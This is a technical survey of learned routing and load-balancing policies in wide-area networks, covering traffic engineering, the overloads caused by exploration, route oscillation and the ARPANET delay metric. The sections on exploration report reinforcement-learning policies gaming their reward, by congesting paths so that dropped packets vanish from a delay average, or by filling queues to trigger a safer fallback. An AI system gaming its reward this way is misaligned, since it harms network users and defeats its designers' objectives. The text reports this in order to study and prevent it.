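# Safety and reliability of learned routing policies in production networks

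## Routing protocols, traffic engineering and learned policies

A learned routing policy is a trained model, usually a neural network, that sets how a computer network divides its traffic among the available paths. It replaces only one part of a conventional routing system. Most of the research concerns wide-area networks (WANs), the long-distance networks that join a cloud company's data centres or carry an internet provider's traffic between cities. The main attraction is speed, since on a large network a neural network can compute a routing in a fraction of the time that conventional optimisation software takes. But a policy can also put more traffic on a link than the link can carry, and then packets queue and routers start to drop them. This can happen during training, since some training methods work by trial and error, or afterwards, when traffic no longer resembles the training data.

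### Shortest paths and fixed weights

Within a network under one owner, routers most often choose paths using OSPF (Open Shortest Path First) or IS-IS (Intermediate System to Intermediate System), two protocols that differ in detail but share a method. The operator assigns each link a numerical weight. Every router sends a list of its own links and their weights to its neighbours, which pass it on until all routers hold the same map. Each router then runs Dijkstra's algorithm on the map to find the path with the lowest total weight to each destination, and stores the first step of that path in its forwarding table. If a link fails, the routers at its two ends announce the loss, all the others recompute their paths, and traffic moves to the shortest remaining path. The weights stay the same whether a link is idle or full, so OSPF and IS-IS are static with respect to load.

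When two paths have equal cost, the router uses both, a practice called equal-cost multipath. It chooses a path for each packet by hashing the addresses and port numbers in the header, so all packets of one connection take the same route and arrive in order. This splits connections roughly evenly, but the traffic may still be uneven because a few connections may be very large. The router also does not check whether the two paths have equal available capacity.

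Suppose site A sends 12 Gb/s (gigabits per second) to site B, and two paths join them, a short one and a long one, each with a capacity of 10 Gb/s. If the short path has the lower total weight, a static protocol sends all the traffic over it, exceeding its capacity by 2 Gb/s while the long path is unused. Alam, Kolar and Thottan (2024), in *Towards AI/ML-Driven Network Traffic Engineering*, describe the same problem from the perspective of an operator, Amazon Web Services. They report that traffic peaks congest links on the shortest paths even when other parts of the network have capacity, and that the operator has to buy extra capacity for those few hot spots.

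The usual measure of how close a network is to this condition is the maximum link utilisation (MLU), the load on the busiest link divided by its capacity. In the example,

MLU = the larger of 12x/10 and 12(1 − x)/10.

At x = 1 the MLU is 1.2. It falls as traffic moves to the long path, reaches its minimum of 0.6 at x = 0.5, and rises as x decreases further. Any x between one sixth and five sixths keeps both paths within capacity.

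An operator could reach x = 0.5 by giving the two paths equal weights. If another 4 Gb/s from elsewhere then joined the long path, an even split would fill that path completely (6 + 4 = 10 Gb/s), whereas x = 2/3 would leave both paths at a utilization of 0.8. The operator cannot set x to 2/3 with weights, because here they allow only all, nothing or an even split. In a real network, each weight also affects the routes between many other pairs of sites.

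### What a TE controller computes

Traffic engineering (TE) means choosing how much traffic each path carries so that links are not overloaded. Large operators use software called a TE controller to do this. *Near-optimal Online Traffic Engineering* (Ghavidel, Namyar et al., 2026) describes the usual cycle. Every five minutes or so, the controller collects measurements from the switches, predicts demand for the next interval, runs an algorithm on the prediction, and installs rules in the routers. These rules split the traffic between each pair of routers across a fixed set of paths, typically 4 to 16.

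The prediction is a traffic matrix, a table of the traffic volume between every source and destination in one time interval. In the two-path example, only one entry matters, 12 Gb/s from A to B. In a large network, the matrix is always an estimate. Some cloud companies now divide their WAN into slices, each with its own controller, so that one faulty controller cannot disrupt the whole network. Comparing the matrices these controllers compute shows how rough the estimates are. *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* (Devraj, Krishnaswamy et al., 2025) compared matrices from different slice controllers in a commercial cloud WAN for the same time window. The figures differed by more than 10% for a quarter of all source-destination pairs.

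Given a traffic matrix, the controller solves an optimisation problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geminet*, write out the version that most research on learned policies uses. Let D(s,t) be the demand from s to t, c(e) the capacity of link e, r(p) the share of a pair's demand on path p, and m the MLU. Then:

minimise m, subject to

- Σ D(s,t) · r(p) ≤ m · c(e) for every link e, where the sum runs over all pairs (s,t) and all of their paths p that cross e;
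- Σ r(p) = 1 for every pair (s,t), where the sum runs over that pair's paths;
- r(p) ≥ 0 for every path p.

The problem is to find the shares that make the busiest link as lightly loaded as possible while sending all of every pair's demand. It doesn't require m to stay below 1, so if demand is too large for the network, the best solution still overloads a link, but keeps the worst overload as small as possible.

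This is a linear program, a type of problem for which reliable solvers exist, and minimising MLU is a natural goal for an internet provider. Cloud companies often have a harder goal. *GATE* (Bothra, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google and two universities, reports that many of them aim for max-min fairness, which means raising the smallest bandwidth allocation as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. This requires solving a series of linear programs. On a large cloud WAN, an exact solver took about 350 seconds, by which time the traffic matrix had drifted by about 20% and the solution was out of date. A fast approximation took about 2 seconds and reached 92% of the optimum. *GATE* estimates that a few percentage points of efficiency can be worth more than $100 million a year in the largest networks.

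### What a learned policy replaces

Here, a policy is a function that maps the observed state of the network to a routing decision. In conventional software, the policy consists of demand prediction and a solver that uses the predicted demand. A learned policy replaces the solver with a trained model, which in some designs also predicts demand. Measurement and router programming stay the same.

A linear-program solver guarantees shares that are optimal for the matrix it received, even if the matrix itself is wrong, but a neural network offers no such guarantee. Designers can make each pair's shares add up to 1 by dividing each share by their total, but this doesn't prevent several pairs from sending too much traffic over the same link. Liu and colleagues tested three learned schemes on a version of GEANT, the European research network, whose links and nodes change over time. Their own scheme,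 Geminet, produced an MLU that averaged 1.12 times the optimum and reached 1.28 times at the 99th percentile. An earlier scheme, SaTE, averaged 1.47 and reached 2.46. A ratio of 2.46 is harmless when the optimal MLU is 0.3, but causes an overload when it is 0.6.

### Two ways to train

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (2026), a paper on a related network management problem, gives the standard definition. At each step, the policy receives a state and produces an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy π to maximise the expected value of Σ γ^t · r_t, the discounted sum of the rewards r_t over all future steps t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

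*Towards Real-Time Routing Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Almasan, Suárez-Varela and colleagues, 2021) applies this framework to routing. The state is the capacity and current load of every link. The policy goes through the demands one at a time, and its action is to pick an intermediate node through which the demand must travel. The reward is the resulting change in MLU. All demands start on their conventional OSPF routes, which the policy tries to improve.

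The two-path example works the same way if the action sets x directly. From x = 1, where the MLU is 1.2, moving to x = 0.7 lowers the MLU to 0.84 and gives a reward of 0.36. Moving on to x = 0.5 gives another 0.24. Ignoring the discount, these rewards add up to the difference between the first MLU and the last, so an overload in the middle of the sequence hardly reduces the policy's total reward if later steps repair it. This is reasonable in a simulator, where no packets are affected until the sequence is complete.

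Almasan and colleagues trained their policy entirely in simulation, on a 14-node network with 100 traffic matrices. They then tested it on two networks not used in training, with 17 and 24 nodes and link capacities set so that OSPF came close to overloading links or did overload them. The policy lowered the MLU by about 22% and 14% on average compared with OSPF. It took 4 and 12 seconds, while a near-optimal search method took 25 to 31 minutes. The networks were small and the traffic was synthetic. Almasan and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no bound on how badly a trained policy may perform, though they add that many conventional heuristics also lack one.

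When the goal is a low MLU and past traffic matrices are on file, training does not need trial and error, because the program can calculate exactly how any set of shares would have affected the network and how a small change in each share would have altered the result. Under the rule given by Liu and colleagues, if a path crosses the busiest link, the MLU rises with the path's share at a rate equal to the pair's demand divided by that link's capacity; for any other path the rate is zero. At x = 0.7 the short path is the busiest and the rate is 12/10 = 1.2, so moving one hundredth of the traffic to the long path lowers the MLU by 0.012. Training repeats this calculation over thousands of recorded matrices and adjusts the model's weights slightly each time. DOTE, the best-known scheme of this kind, computes path shares directly from recent traffic, with no separate forecast. *Learning to Flow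 (Between Datacenters)* (2026) reports that learning routings directly from past data beats methods that first predict demand, in both solution quality and speed.

The direct method needs a formula for the outcome, but queues and delays in a real network have no simple formula because senders slow down when they notice lost packets. When the goal involves queues or delays, researchers instead use reinforcement learning in a detailed simulator. *Towards Near-Real-Time Telemetry-Aware Routing with Neural Routing Algorithms* (Boltres, Freymuth and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulator that tracks individual packets.

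All of this is offline training, in which the model learns from records or in simulation and its weights stay fixed while it routes real traffic. The alternative is to keep learning on the live network, where every trial action moves customers' packets. The literature uses "online" loosely, so readers can't tell from the term alone which of the two is meant. Alam and colleagues reserve it for models whose parameters change at short intervals during operation. Ghavidel and colleagues use it for a solver that reacts immediately to each change in demand and involves no learning.

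### Shares, weights or flows

Learned policies also differ in their output, which affects how a mistake spreads. The most common output is a set of path shares, the r(p) of the optimisation above. DOTE and Teal (a scheme for very large networks) both produce shares. Shares allow fine adjustment, so an error of 0.05 in x moves 0.6 Gb/s in the example and leaves the rest of the traffic where it was.

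Other policies output link weights. LOGGIA, by Boltres and colleagues, predicts a weight for every link, and the routers then send traffic along the least-cost paths as usual, so every packet follows a path that a conventional protocol could have chosen. But small errors in the weights can have large effects. If the two paths in the example have nearly equal weights, a slight change in one weight can move all 12 Gb/s from one path to the other.

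A policy may instead choose which flows to reroute and leave the rest on their default paths. Alam and colleagues' example is CFR-RL, a 2020 scheme that uses reinforcement learning to select a small number of critical flows and reroutes only those. The policy of Almasan and colleagues is similar in that it also handles one demand at a time, but it works through all of them.

### How far learned routing has reached production

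The systems that operators describe publicly are conventional. Bothra and colleagues cite the approximate algorithms used in Google's B4 network and in SWAN, Microsoft's controller. Microsoft's *Born in the research lab a decade ago, SWAN continues to accelerate* traces SWAN from an early-2010s prototype to long-term use in the company's cloud. Learned schemes have got as far as tests on operators' recorded data. *Teal* (2022), for example, ran several orders of magnitude faster than the production solver on recorded traffic matrices from Microsoft's WAN.

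Researchers give different reasons for the gap. Devraj and colleagues, some of them engineers at Microsoft and Meta, call deep-learning approaches to TE "under-deployed". They blame poor generalisation (models that do well on familiar traffic do worse in new conditions) and limited interpretability (engineers cannot see why the model chose a given routing). Bothra and colleagues grant that learned solvers "show promise" for speed but set them aside because they do not support objectives such as max-min fairness. Ghavidel and colleagues point to poor worst-case behaviour.

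These three teams all propose conventional methods, so they have some interest in finding fault with learned ones. But people who build learned policies agree with much of their criticism. *Traffic Engineering in Large-scale Networks with Generalizable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that most earlier models are trained and tested on the same topology and perform poorly on a new one. Liu and colleagues, writing in May 2026, judge that existing learned schemes "remain impractical". They note that an operational WAN may go through tens of distinct topologies in a few weeks, and that a model with a fixed list of paths becomes unusable at the first change. HARP, which can handle such changes, needed more than 80 GiB of GPU memory to train on a network of 754 nodes. Geminet needs less than 10 GiB, which removes one obstacle, but its tests also used public traces and synthetic traffic.

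None of these works reports a learned policy that divides traffic in a live WAN, though operators do not publish everything they run, so an unannounced deployment is possible. It is also unclear how long speed will remain an argument for learned policies. The solver of Ghavidel and colleagues re-optimises within seconds of a change in an emulated network of about 750 nodes, without a trained model that could fail. Learning on the live network is further off. Alam and colleagues, who otherwise expect much from machine learning, call its results in networking so far "arguably underwhelming" and list learning to control operating networks in real time as an open area of research.

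## How exploration overloads links

Exploration means taking actions other than the one that currently looks best, to learn their effects. Reinforcement learning depends on it, because always repeating the best-known action provides no data on whether another would do better. In a simulator, a bad trial wastes only computing time, but on a live network it can overload a link. How often this happens depends on the form of exploration and on how busy the network is.

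### Three forms of exploration

The simplest rule picks a random action with a small probability ε (epsilon) and the best action found so far otherwise. It needs a finite list of actions. In the two-path example, where x is the share of traffic on the short path, the list could be the eleven splits 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. With ε = 0.1, the policy draws a random split in one step out of ten, and is as likely to draw x = 1 as x = 0.5.

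A policy with a continuous output can add noise instead. For example, it might compute x = 0.5 and add a random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. About two thirds of the sums fall between 0.3 and 0.7. The program sets any sum below 0 to 0 and any sum above 1 to 1.

In the third form, the policy itself is random. The neural network outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the controller samples from it. Training shifts probability towards actions that earned more reward, so the distribution usually narrows over time. If it narrows too early, the policy stops learning, so many designers add an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the distribution spread out.

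The effect of a random draw on the network depends on what the draw decides. In *Robust Path Selection in Software-defined WANs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pouryousef, Gao and Towsley (2022) use a random policy with an entropy bonus to choose which paths are available, and a linear program then divides the traffic among them. A poor draw may leave too few good paths, but the program still finds the best split across the paths it has. If a draw leaves a pair of sites with no path, the controller adds the shortest one, which keeps the sites connected but does not prevent an overload.

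### The same noise at different loads

When the action is a traffic split, the chance of an overload is simple to calculate. Each of the two paths carries up to 10 Gb/s. If the demand is D Gb/s and a fraction x of it goes to one path, both paths stay within capacity as long as x is within 10/D − 0.5 of 0.5. The table gives the safe range of x for four demands, and the share of steps that overload a link when a policy that has already found the best split, x = 0.5, explores around it.

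| Demand | Safe range of x | Overloads with Gaussian noise of 0.2 | Overloads with ε = 0.1 and eleven splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Gb/s | 0 to 1 | none | none |
| 12 Gb/s | 0.167 to 0.833 | about 10% | about 4% |
| 16 Gb/s | 0.375 to 0.625 | about 53% | about 7% |
| 19 Gb/s | 0.474 to 0.526 | about 90% | about 9% |

The noise is the same in every row, so exploration that is harmless at night can overload a link in most steps at the evening peak. To keep overloads to 1% of steps, a designer would have to cut the standard deviation to about 0.13 at 12 Gb/s, 0.05 at 16 Gb/s and 0.01 at 19 Gb/s. But less noise makes the trials more alike, so the policy needs more of them to learn which split is better. Learning is therefore slowest when the network is busy, which is also when better routing helps most.

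These figures also understate overloads early in training, when the policy has not yet found the best split. With noise of 0.2 around x = 0.7, about 26% of steps overload a link at 12 Gb/s, compared with 10% around x = 0.5.

An overload can cause packet loss within seconds, but the controller may not react for minutes. At 12 Gb/s and x = 0.9, the short path receives 10.8 Gb/s, which is 0.8 Gb/s too much. This excess of 100 MB per second fills a router's 100 MB buffer in one second, after which the router drops about 7% of the packets on that path. Dinh, Quang and Leguay (2024) note in *Safe Load Balancing in Software-Defined-Networking* that controllers collect statistics only every few minutes, to limit the load on the control channel, and give five minutes as the interval for a Huawei controller. With that interval, a bad trial could stay in place for 299 seconds after the buffer is full.

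### Queues, slower senders and misleading rewards

The overload also corrupts the reward the policy learns from. Suppose a policy acts ten times a second and returns to x = 0.5 once the buffer is full. The short path now receives 6 Gb/s and sends out 10 Gb/s, so the buffer takes 0.2 seconds to empty. For those two steps, packets wait in a queue caused by an earlier action. If the reward measures delay, the policy receives a low reward for the right action.

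A slow controller has a different problem, which is that its measurements can understate the overload. Most senders use TCP, which reduces its sending rate when packets are lost. After a few minutes of loss, the demand recorded in the next traffic matrix may be well below what customers want to send. Link measurements also hide part of the damage, since a link never carries more than its capacity. By the formula, x = 0.9 and x = 1 give an MLU of 1.08 and 1.2, but the counters on the full link would read 1.0 in both cases, so a reward based on those counters would not distinguish between them.

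Some rewards even favour overload. Dinh and colleagues point out that a policy trained to minimise average delay can gain by congesting a path, because packets that the router drops no longer count towards the average. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) argues more broadly that most reinforcement-learning methods for traffic engineering overlook safety in both training and use, and frequently violate link capacities to increase reward. A designer can subtract a penalty for lost traffic, but Dinh and colleagues report that the right weighting of loss against delay depends heavily on the network.

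When several policies explore at once, a policy's reward may also reflect another policy's action. Suppose two controllers each send 6 Gb/s over the two paths, both with x = 0.7, so that the short path carries 8.4 Gb/s and the MLU is 0.84. The first controller tries x = 0.6, which alone would lower the MLU to 0.78, but in the same step the second tries x = 0.9, and the MLU rises to 0.90. If both are rewarded for lowering the MLU, the first is penalized even though its own change helped.

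Independent noise partly cancels, however. If both controllers explore around x = 0.5 with noise of 0.2, they overload a link in about 2% of steps, whereas a single controller with all 12 Gb/s does so in 10%. The main drawback of exploring together is therefore slower and less reliable learning. Designs that give all routers a common reward have this problem. In *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (2025), the routers receive a reward signal whenever a packet reaches its destination. In *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Routing*, they receive one reward per training period, based on the whole network's average routing time. Each router then needs many periods to separate its own effect from the other routers' effects.

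### Q-routing

The conflict between exploration and load already appears in one of the first learned routing schemes. In 1993 Boyan and Littman, in *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks*, introduced Q-routing, in which every node learns while it forwards packets. Node x keeps a table Q(d, y) of estimated delivery times to each destination d through each neighbour y, and sends each packet to the neighbour with the lowest estimate. That neighbour immediately returns t, its own estimate of the time remaining. If the packet spent time q in x's queue and time s in transmission, x updates its table:

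new Q(d, y) = old Q(d, y) + η · (q + s + t − old Q(d, y))

The learning rate η was usually 0.5. At that rate, if the old estimate is 20 and the new evidence adds up to 6 + 1 + 17 = 24, the new estimate is 22.

Boyan and Littman tested this in a simulator, mainly on an irregular grid of 36 nodes. Under heavy traffic, shortest-path routing congested two nodes in the middle of the grid, while Q-routing sent some packets around them on longer routes and handled a higher load. When traffic rose during a run, Q-routing adapted quickly. When traffic fell again, the nodes adapted slowly and never fully returned to the shortest paths, because they lacked exploration. A node updates only the estimate for the neighbour it uses, so if it overestimates the delivery time on a good route, it may never try that route again.

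Random trial packets would have fixed this, but Boyan and Littman rejected them for two reasons. First, a network changes constantly, so the initial period of exploration would never end. Second, packets sent in a poor direction lengthen queues, which slows every packet behind them and lengthens the queues further. Since each node has only local information, the extra congestion changes the routing problem for all the other nodes.

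Boyan and Littman tried an alternative called "full echo", in which a node asks all its neighbours for their current estimates before each decision. The simulator carried these messages on a separate channel, so they caused no congestion. At low load, full echo matched shortest-path routing. At high load, it did worse than plain Q-routing, which explored less, because it kept switching most of the traffic between two bottlenecks. Delayed measurements can also cause this kind of oscillation. They acknowledge that their simulations were not fully realistic, but the result fits the arithmetic of the two-path example.

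Later designs kept the idea of exploring with messages instead of customers' packets. Varadarajan and Ramakrishnan, in *Reinforcing Reachable Routes*, describe schemes that send out small probes, known as ants, independently of the data traffic. Some ants follow the current routing tables, which then settle on the shortest paths. Others choose every link with equal probability and so never stop exploring. Probes add little load, so they measure only how a path performs under its current traffic. If a probe crosses the long path in 20 milliseconds, operators still can't tell what the delay will be after another 5 Gb/s has moved there.

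### Why exploration cannot simply end

Exploring once, during a quiet week, and then fixing the policy works only while conditions stay similar. If another 4 Gb/s joins the long path in the two-path example, a policy that stopped exploring at x = 0.5 stays there, even though x = 2/3 is now better.

There are two exceptions. A policy that receives the traffic matrix as input can respond correctly to the extra 4 Gb/s if its training included similar cases, and training directly on recorded matrices requires no trials. The difficulty remains for policies that learn from measured delay or loss and then encounter conditions their training did not cover.

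In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) tested this on a related problem, using a simulated system that distributes web requests among servers. They switched between workloads taken from a production cluster. A policy that explored only once did poorly on new workloads, while one that explored again for each new workload learned to perform well on all of them. Permanent low-level exploration led to poor policies in their experiments and was hard to tune.

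### A load balancer that collapsed during training

The best-documented case of exploration causing a collapse is in *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues trained a load balancer, a program that assigns incoming requests to servers. The problem resembles routing, with servers in place of paths and request queues in place of router buffers.

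The simulated system had ten servers of different speeds. For each request, the policy took the length of every queue as input and chose a server and a timeout. If the server didn't answer within the timeout, the load balancer sent a copy of the request to another server. Copies help when one server is slow, but they add work for the others. At each step, the policy received a penalty equal to the number of unfinished requests multiplied by the time since the last step, so it had to keep the total waiting time low.

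Without protection, the system collapsed within the first 1% of the experiment. The untrained policy sent too many copies and often chose the wrong server. Queues grew, and the policy could not make up for its earlier mistakes, so response times rose without limit. A policy in this state has little chance to learn, because the backlog makes every action look bad.

Mao and colleagues then added a fallback, a simple method that takes over when the system becomes unsafe. If any queue reached 100 requests, the load balancer stopped using the learned policy and sent each request to the server with the shortest queue, without making copies. It switched back once all queues were empty. The shortest-queue rule is slower than a good learned policy, but it will always clear the backlog as long as the total load is below the servers' combined capacity.

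The fallback performed better than the untrained policy, so the policy could raise its reward by filling a queue to trigger the fallback. The designers therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward for all the time the fallback was active. They also proved that a limit of this kind does not change the best policy, provided that the best policy would never enter an unsafe state even without the limit.

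The program adjusted the amount of exploration automatically. If the fallback began to trigger repeatedly after being inactive for 500,000 actions, the program treated this as a workload change and raised the entropy bonus. It then lowered the bonus slowly, by 0.0001 per action.

In the main experiment, the workload changed three times without warning. First the mix of request sizes shifted, then the request rate doubled, then the servers swapped speeds. After each change, the old policy pushed a queue past 100 requests, the fallback took over, and the policy gradually adapted. No queue reached 300, and response times stayed below the 100-millisecond target. After adapting, the learned policy beat the best fixed rule by 9.8% on the first workload and 11.5% on the third, in both mean and 90th-percentile response time.

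Mao and colleagues state that their method never performs worse than the fallback alone. That claim is too strong during exploration, because the fallback starts only after the learned policy has built up a queue, and it started regularly in early training. They set the thresholds by hand and do not expect them to suit other applications.

They also suggest packet routing as a good fit because it offers many actions per second and quick feedback. That may hold for a router that decides packet by packet, but a TE controller that acts every five minutes is much slower. With their settings, the entropy bonus can reach 10 and then takes 100,000 actions to return to zero, which would be 347 days at one action every five minutes. The fallback would also need its own, faster measurements, because a buffer can fill in a second.

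In a follow-up with more realistic workloads, Hamadanian and colleagues confirmed that a fallback was needed. Without one, response times could again grow without limit. Their fallback stopped all copying when a queue passed 50 requests and returned control when every queue had fewer than 3. Because of this evidence, they gave the same protection to every method they compared.

### A learned load balancer on physical machines

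Because simulated servers leave out much of what happens in real ones, Yao, Ding and Clausen trained their policies directly on a laboratory system of web servers, running as virtual machines on four physical computers (*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Network Load Balancing in Data Center*, 2022). The smaller set-up had two load balancers and seven servers hosting a copy of Wikipedia, with traffic from a recorded 24-hour trace. Training lasted 72 episodes of 60 seconds each, at traffic rates high enough to use 80% to 95% of the servers' computing capacity. Such heavy load would be the most dangerous time to explore on a live service, but no customers depended on this system.

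The design also limited the harm a bad trial could do. A neural network was too slow to choose a server for each of several hundred requests per second, so the policy only estimated each server's speed, four times a second. A conventional rule then used those estimates and the number of open connections to send each request to the server with the shortest expected delay. In the best-performing version, the estimates could range only from 1.0 to 2.0, so even a random trial could rate one server at most twice as fast as another. Because the rule also counted open connections, it still steered requests away from a server that was filling up.

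Yao and colleagues compared this version, in which the load balancers trained jointly, with the same rule using fixed speeds. At 696.5 requests per second, the jointly trained version more than halved the completion time for Wikipedia pages. At the highest rate, 796.3 per second, it was about 25% slower than the fixed-speed rule, though results varied widely between runs. With six load balancers and 24 servers, it was about 2% slower than the best conventional method, partly because the coordination required for joint training lengthened the interval between actions by 24%.

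The experiment shows that a policy can learn on real machines with real delays. It is weaker evidence about safety on a production network, because the traffic was replayed and the policy divided requests among servers rather than choosing network paths.

### Moving exploration off the live network

Most later work tries to avoid free exploration on a live network. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls unsafe exploration in real networks unacceptable and adds that simulators of them are imperfect. One alternative is to take measurements on a test network. *DRL-driven RAN Slicing Management* (2026), which studies how to divide a mobile network's radio capacity among services, tested each of 20 possible actions, including bad ones, for three hours at each of two traffic loads. This gave 1,440 samples, of which 70% were used to train the policy and the rest to validate it.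 The method suits a short list of actions, but ten pairs of sites with eleven possible splits each give about 26 billion combinations.

A policy can also learn from existing logs. Li, Zha and colleagues (2023) did this for load shedding (refusing some requests so that servers can recover from overload) in *Mitigating Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Logs are safe to use but cover only what the old system did. If a static protocol has always sent all traffic over the short path, the logs show the delay at x = 1 but not at x = 0.5.

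Designers now tend to restrict any exploration a policy does on the network. Dinh and colleagues correct each trial split before it takes effect, which kept links within capacity during training in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Path Selection for Programmable Networks* (2025), a proof of concept, shifts traffic gradually to another path as the queue on the current one grows. With a higher learning rate, that policy settled sooner because it tried fewer paths. However, too little exploration can also be inefficient. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) cites research on drivers who learn to choose between parallel roads, in which very low exploration left them in an inefficient pattern.

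### The public record of incidents

The collapses described above all happened in simulators. None of these papers attributes an outage on a live network to a learned routing policy, but operators' incident reports would be a better place to look for outages than research papers.

Even a clean record would mean little unless it also showed how much use it covered. If learned policies ran for N network-years without an outage, the usual 95% upper limit on the outage rate would be about 3/N per year. A hundred network-years would put the limit at 3% a year, but one network-year would give no useful limit. The research described so far includes no learned policy that divides traffic in a live WAN, so the known value of N is zero. An unannounced deployment could also have failed without anyone outside the company learning of it, particularly if the public explanation mentioned only congestion.

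## Old measurements and oscillating routes

A policy can overload links even if it never takes a random action. Its decisions change the load on each link, and the controller measures those loads and passes them to the policy as its next input. Collecting measurements takes time, so the policy may respond to a load that its own last decision has already removed. If it responds too strongly, traffic swings back and forth between paths, which engineers call route oscillation.

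### A rule that always picks the emptier path

Suppose the controller in the two-path example sends all the traffic over whichever path carried less in the previous interval, starting with the short path. The first measurement shows a full short path and an empty long one, so all 12 Gb/s moves to the long path. The next measurement shows the reverse, and all the traffic moves back. In every interval one link receives 120% of its capacity while the other is idle. If senders do not slow down, the network drops a sixth of the traffic, although an even split would fit easily.

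An operator could easily miss this oscillation. Each link alternates between carrying 10 Gb/s and carrying nothing, so on a graph of hourly averages it appears half empty.

The swing arises mainly when the controller's inputs include telemetry, meaning link loads, queue lengths or delays. Researchers want to use telemetry because it shows a burst of traffic within milliseconds. A controller that uses only a traffic matrix receives the same input, 12 Gb/s from A to B, whichever path the traffic takes, so it chooses x = 0.5 every time. An outdated matrix causes errors when demand changes, but routing has little effect on the matrix, except where lost packets make senders slow down.

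### Smaller steps and averaging

A controller that can split traffic does not have to move all of it at once. Suppose it corrects a fraction k of the imbalance it measured:

new x = x − k · (measured x − 0.5)

If the measurement describes the current split, k = 1 balances the paths in one step, and any k between 0 and 2 balances them eventually. With older measurements, the paths still balance eventually, but k has to stay between 0 and 1 if the measurement is one interval old, and between 0 and about 0.62 if it is two intervals old. The table shows what happens with measurements one interval old when all the traffic starts on the short path.

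| k | x after each of the next six updates | Intervals with an overloaded link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0, 0, 0.50, 1, 1 | 4 of 6, and the cycle never ends |
| 0.5 | 0.75, 0.50, 0.38, 0.38, 0.44, 0.50 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.88, 0.75, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55, 0.53 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.82, 0.78, 0.75 | 3 of 6 |

With old measurements, the setting that was ideal with current ones makes the split oscillate forever. At k = 0.1 the split never overshoots, but the short path stays overloaded for three more intervals, which is 15 minutes for a controller that acts every five minutes.

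The right k also changes with load. A controller that doesn't know the total demand might instead shift traffic in proportion to the difference in utilisation between the two paths. If it moves 0.35 of that difference, k is 0.84 when demand is 12 Gb/s and 1.12 when demand is 16 Gb/s. With measurements one interval old, traffic settles at 12 Gb/s but swings more and more widely between the paths at 16 Gb/s.

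Averaging is the other common remedy. Suppose a controller overreacts by setting the next x 0.15 below 0.5 for every 0.1 that the measured x is above 0.5. Even with current measurements, x goes from 0.6 to 0.35, 0.73, 0.16 and then 1. If the controller instead responds to an average that weights the latest measurement and the previous average equally, x goes from 0.6 to 0.35, 0.54 and 0.49, and the oscillation dies out. This remedy also slows the response, because the average reflects only half of a traffic surge after one interval and three quarters after two. Averaging does not help the rule that always picks the emptier path, because that rule still has only two splits to choose from.

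### The ARPANET's delay metric

Engineers met this problem decades ago on the ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet. It routed packets according to measured conditions from the start. In *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric*, Khanna and Zinky (1989) describe how that went wrong and how they fixed it.

In the original 1969 design, the cost of a link was the length of its queue at one instant plus a constant. Queues changed so quickly that routes oscillated and packets looped. In May 1979 the network switched to Dijkstra's algorithm, which OSPF also uses, and to a steadier cost, the link's average packet delay over ten seconds. A node announced a new cost when the average had changed enough, and at least every 50 seconds.

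This worked well in light traffic, when delay depends mostly on the speed and length of the line. In heavy traffic, most of the delay came from queues, which disappear once the traffic moves elsewhere. Khanna and Zinky give the example of two equal links joining two parts of a network. If most routes use link A, its delay rises, and every node switches to link B. Ten seconds later B has the long delay and they all switch back, so only half of the capacity between the two parts is in use at any time.

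Several features of the design made the swings larger. A busy line could have a routing metric 20 times that of a quiet line of the same speed, enough to drive away nearly all its traffic, and the design did not limit how much the metric could change between updates. The nodes also changed their routes at almost the same time, because an announcement crossed the network in much less than a second.

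Khanna and Zinky used the ARPANET's topology and peak-hour traffic from July 1987 to calculate how much traffic leaves a link when its cost rises. If an average link cost four times as much as the others, over 90% of its traffic moved to other routes. Under the delay metric, a link reached that cost when it was only 75% full. Under their revised metric, a link that full would have twice the normal cost and lose less than 30% of its traffic.

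The revised metric, installed that month, kept the route calculation and changed only the costs. Each node converted the measured delay into an estimate of utilisation and averaged it with the previous average, giving the two equal weight. For an ordinary 56 kb/s line, the cost stayed at 30 units until the line was half full and then rose to at most 90. The cost of a full line was therefore no higher than that of three idle ones, so traffic would take a detour of at most two extra links to avoid it. Each update could change the cost by only a little more than 15 units, so a rise from 30 to 90 took about four updates, or roughly 40 seconds. A line that had just come into service started at its maximum cost, so that traffic moved onto it gradually.

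Between May and August 1987, the average round-trip delay at peak hours fell from 635 to 339 milliseconds, even though traffic rose by 13%. The number of packets dropped because of congestion also fell sharply. Some of the improvement came from a change in the traffic, which had shorter distances to travel in August. The shortest available route averaged 3.24 links, compared with 3.97 in May. Khanna and Zinky, who designed the metric, attribute most of the gain to steadier routes and better sharing of load, and estimate that the network's effective capacity rose by 25%.

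The limits kept the oscillation small but did not always eliminate it. They also relied on traffic being made up of many small flows, because each node still sent everything for one destination over a single link. In the two-path example, all 12 Gb/s would still have to take one path or the other. Static protocols such as OSPF avoid the oscillation.

### LOGGIA: training with the delay included

A neural network has no built-in limit on how strongly it responds to a measurement. It can learn a suitable response if training includes realistic delays, but if the simulator supplies measurements instantly, training may favour a response that is too strong for the production network. In the two-path example, a policy trained with current measurements could learn k = 1, which makes the routing oscillate forever when measurements arrive one interval late.

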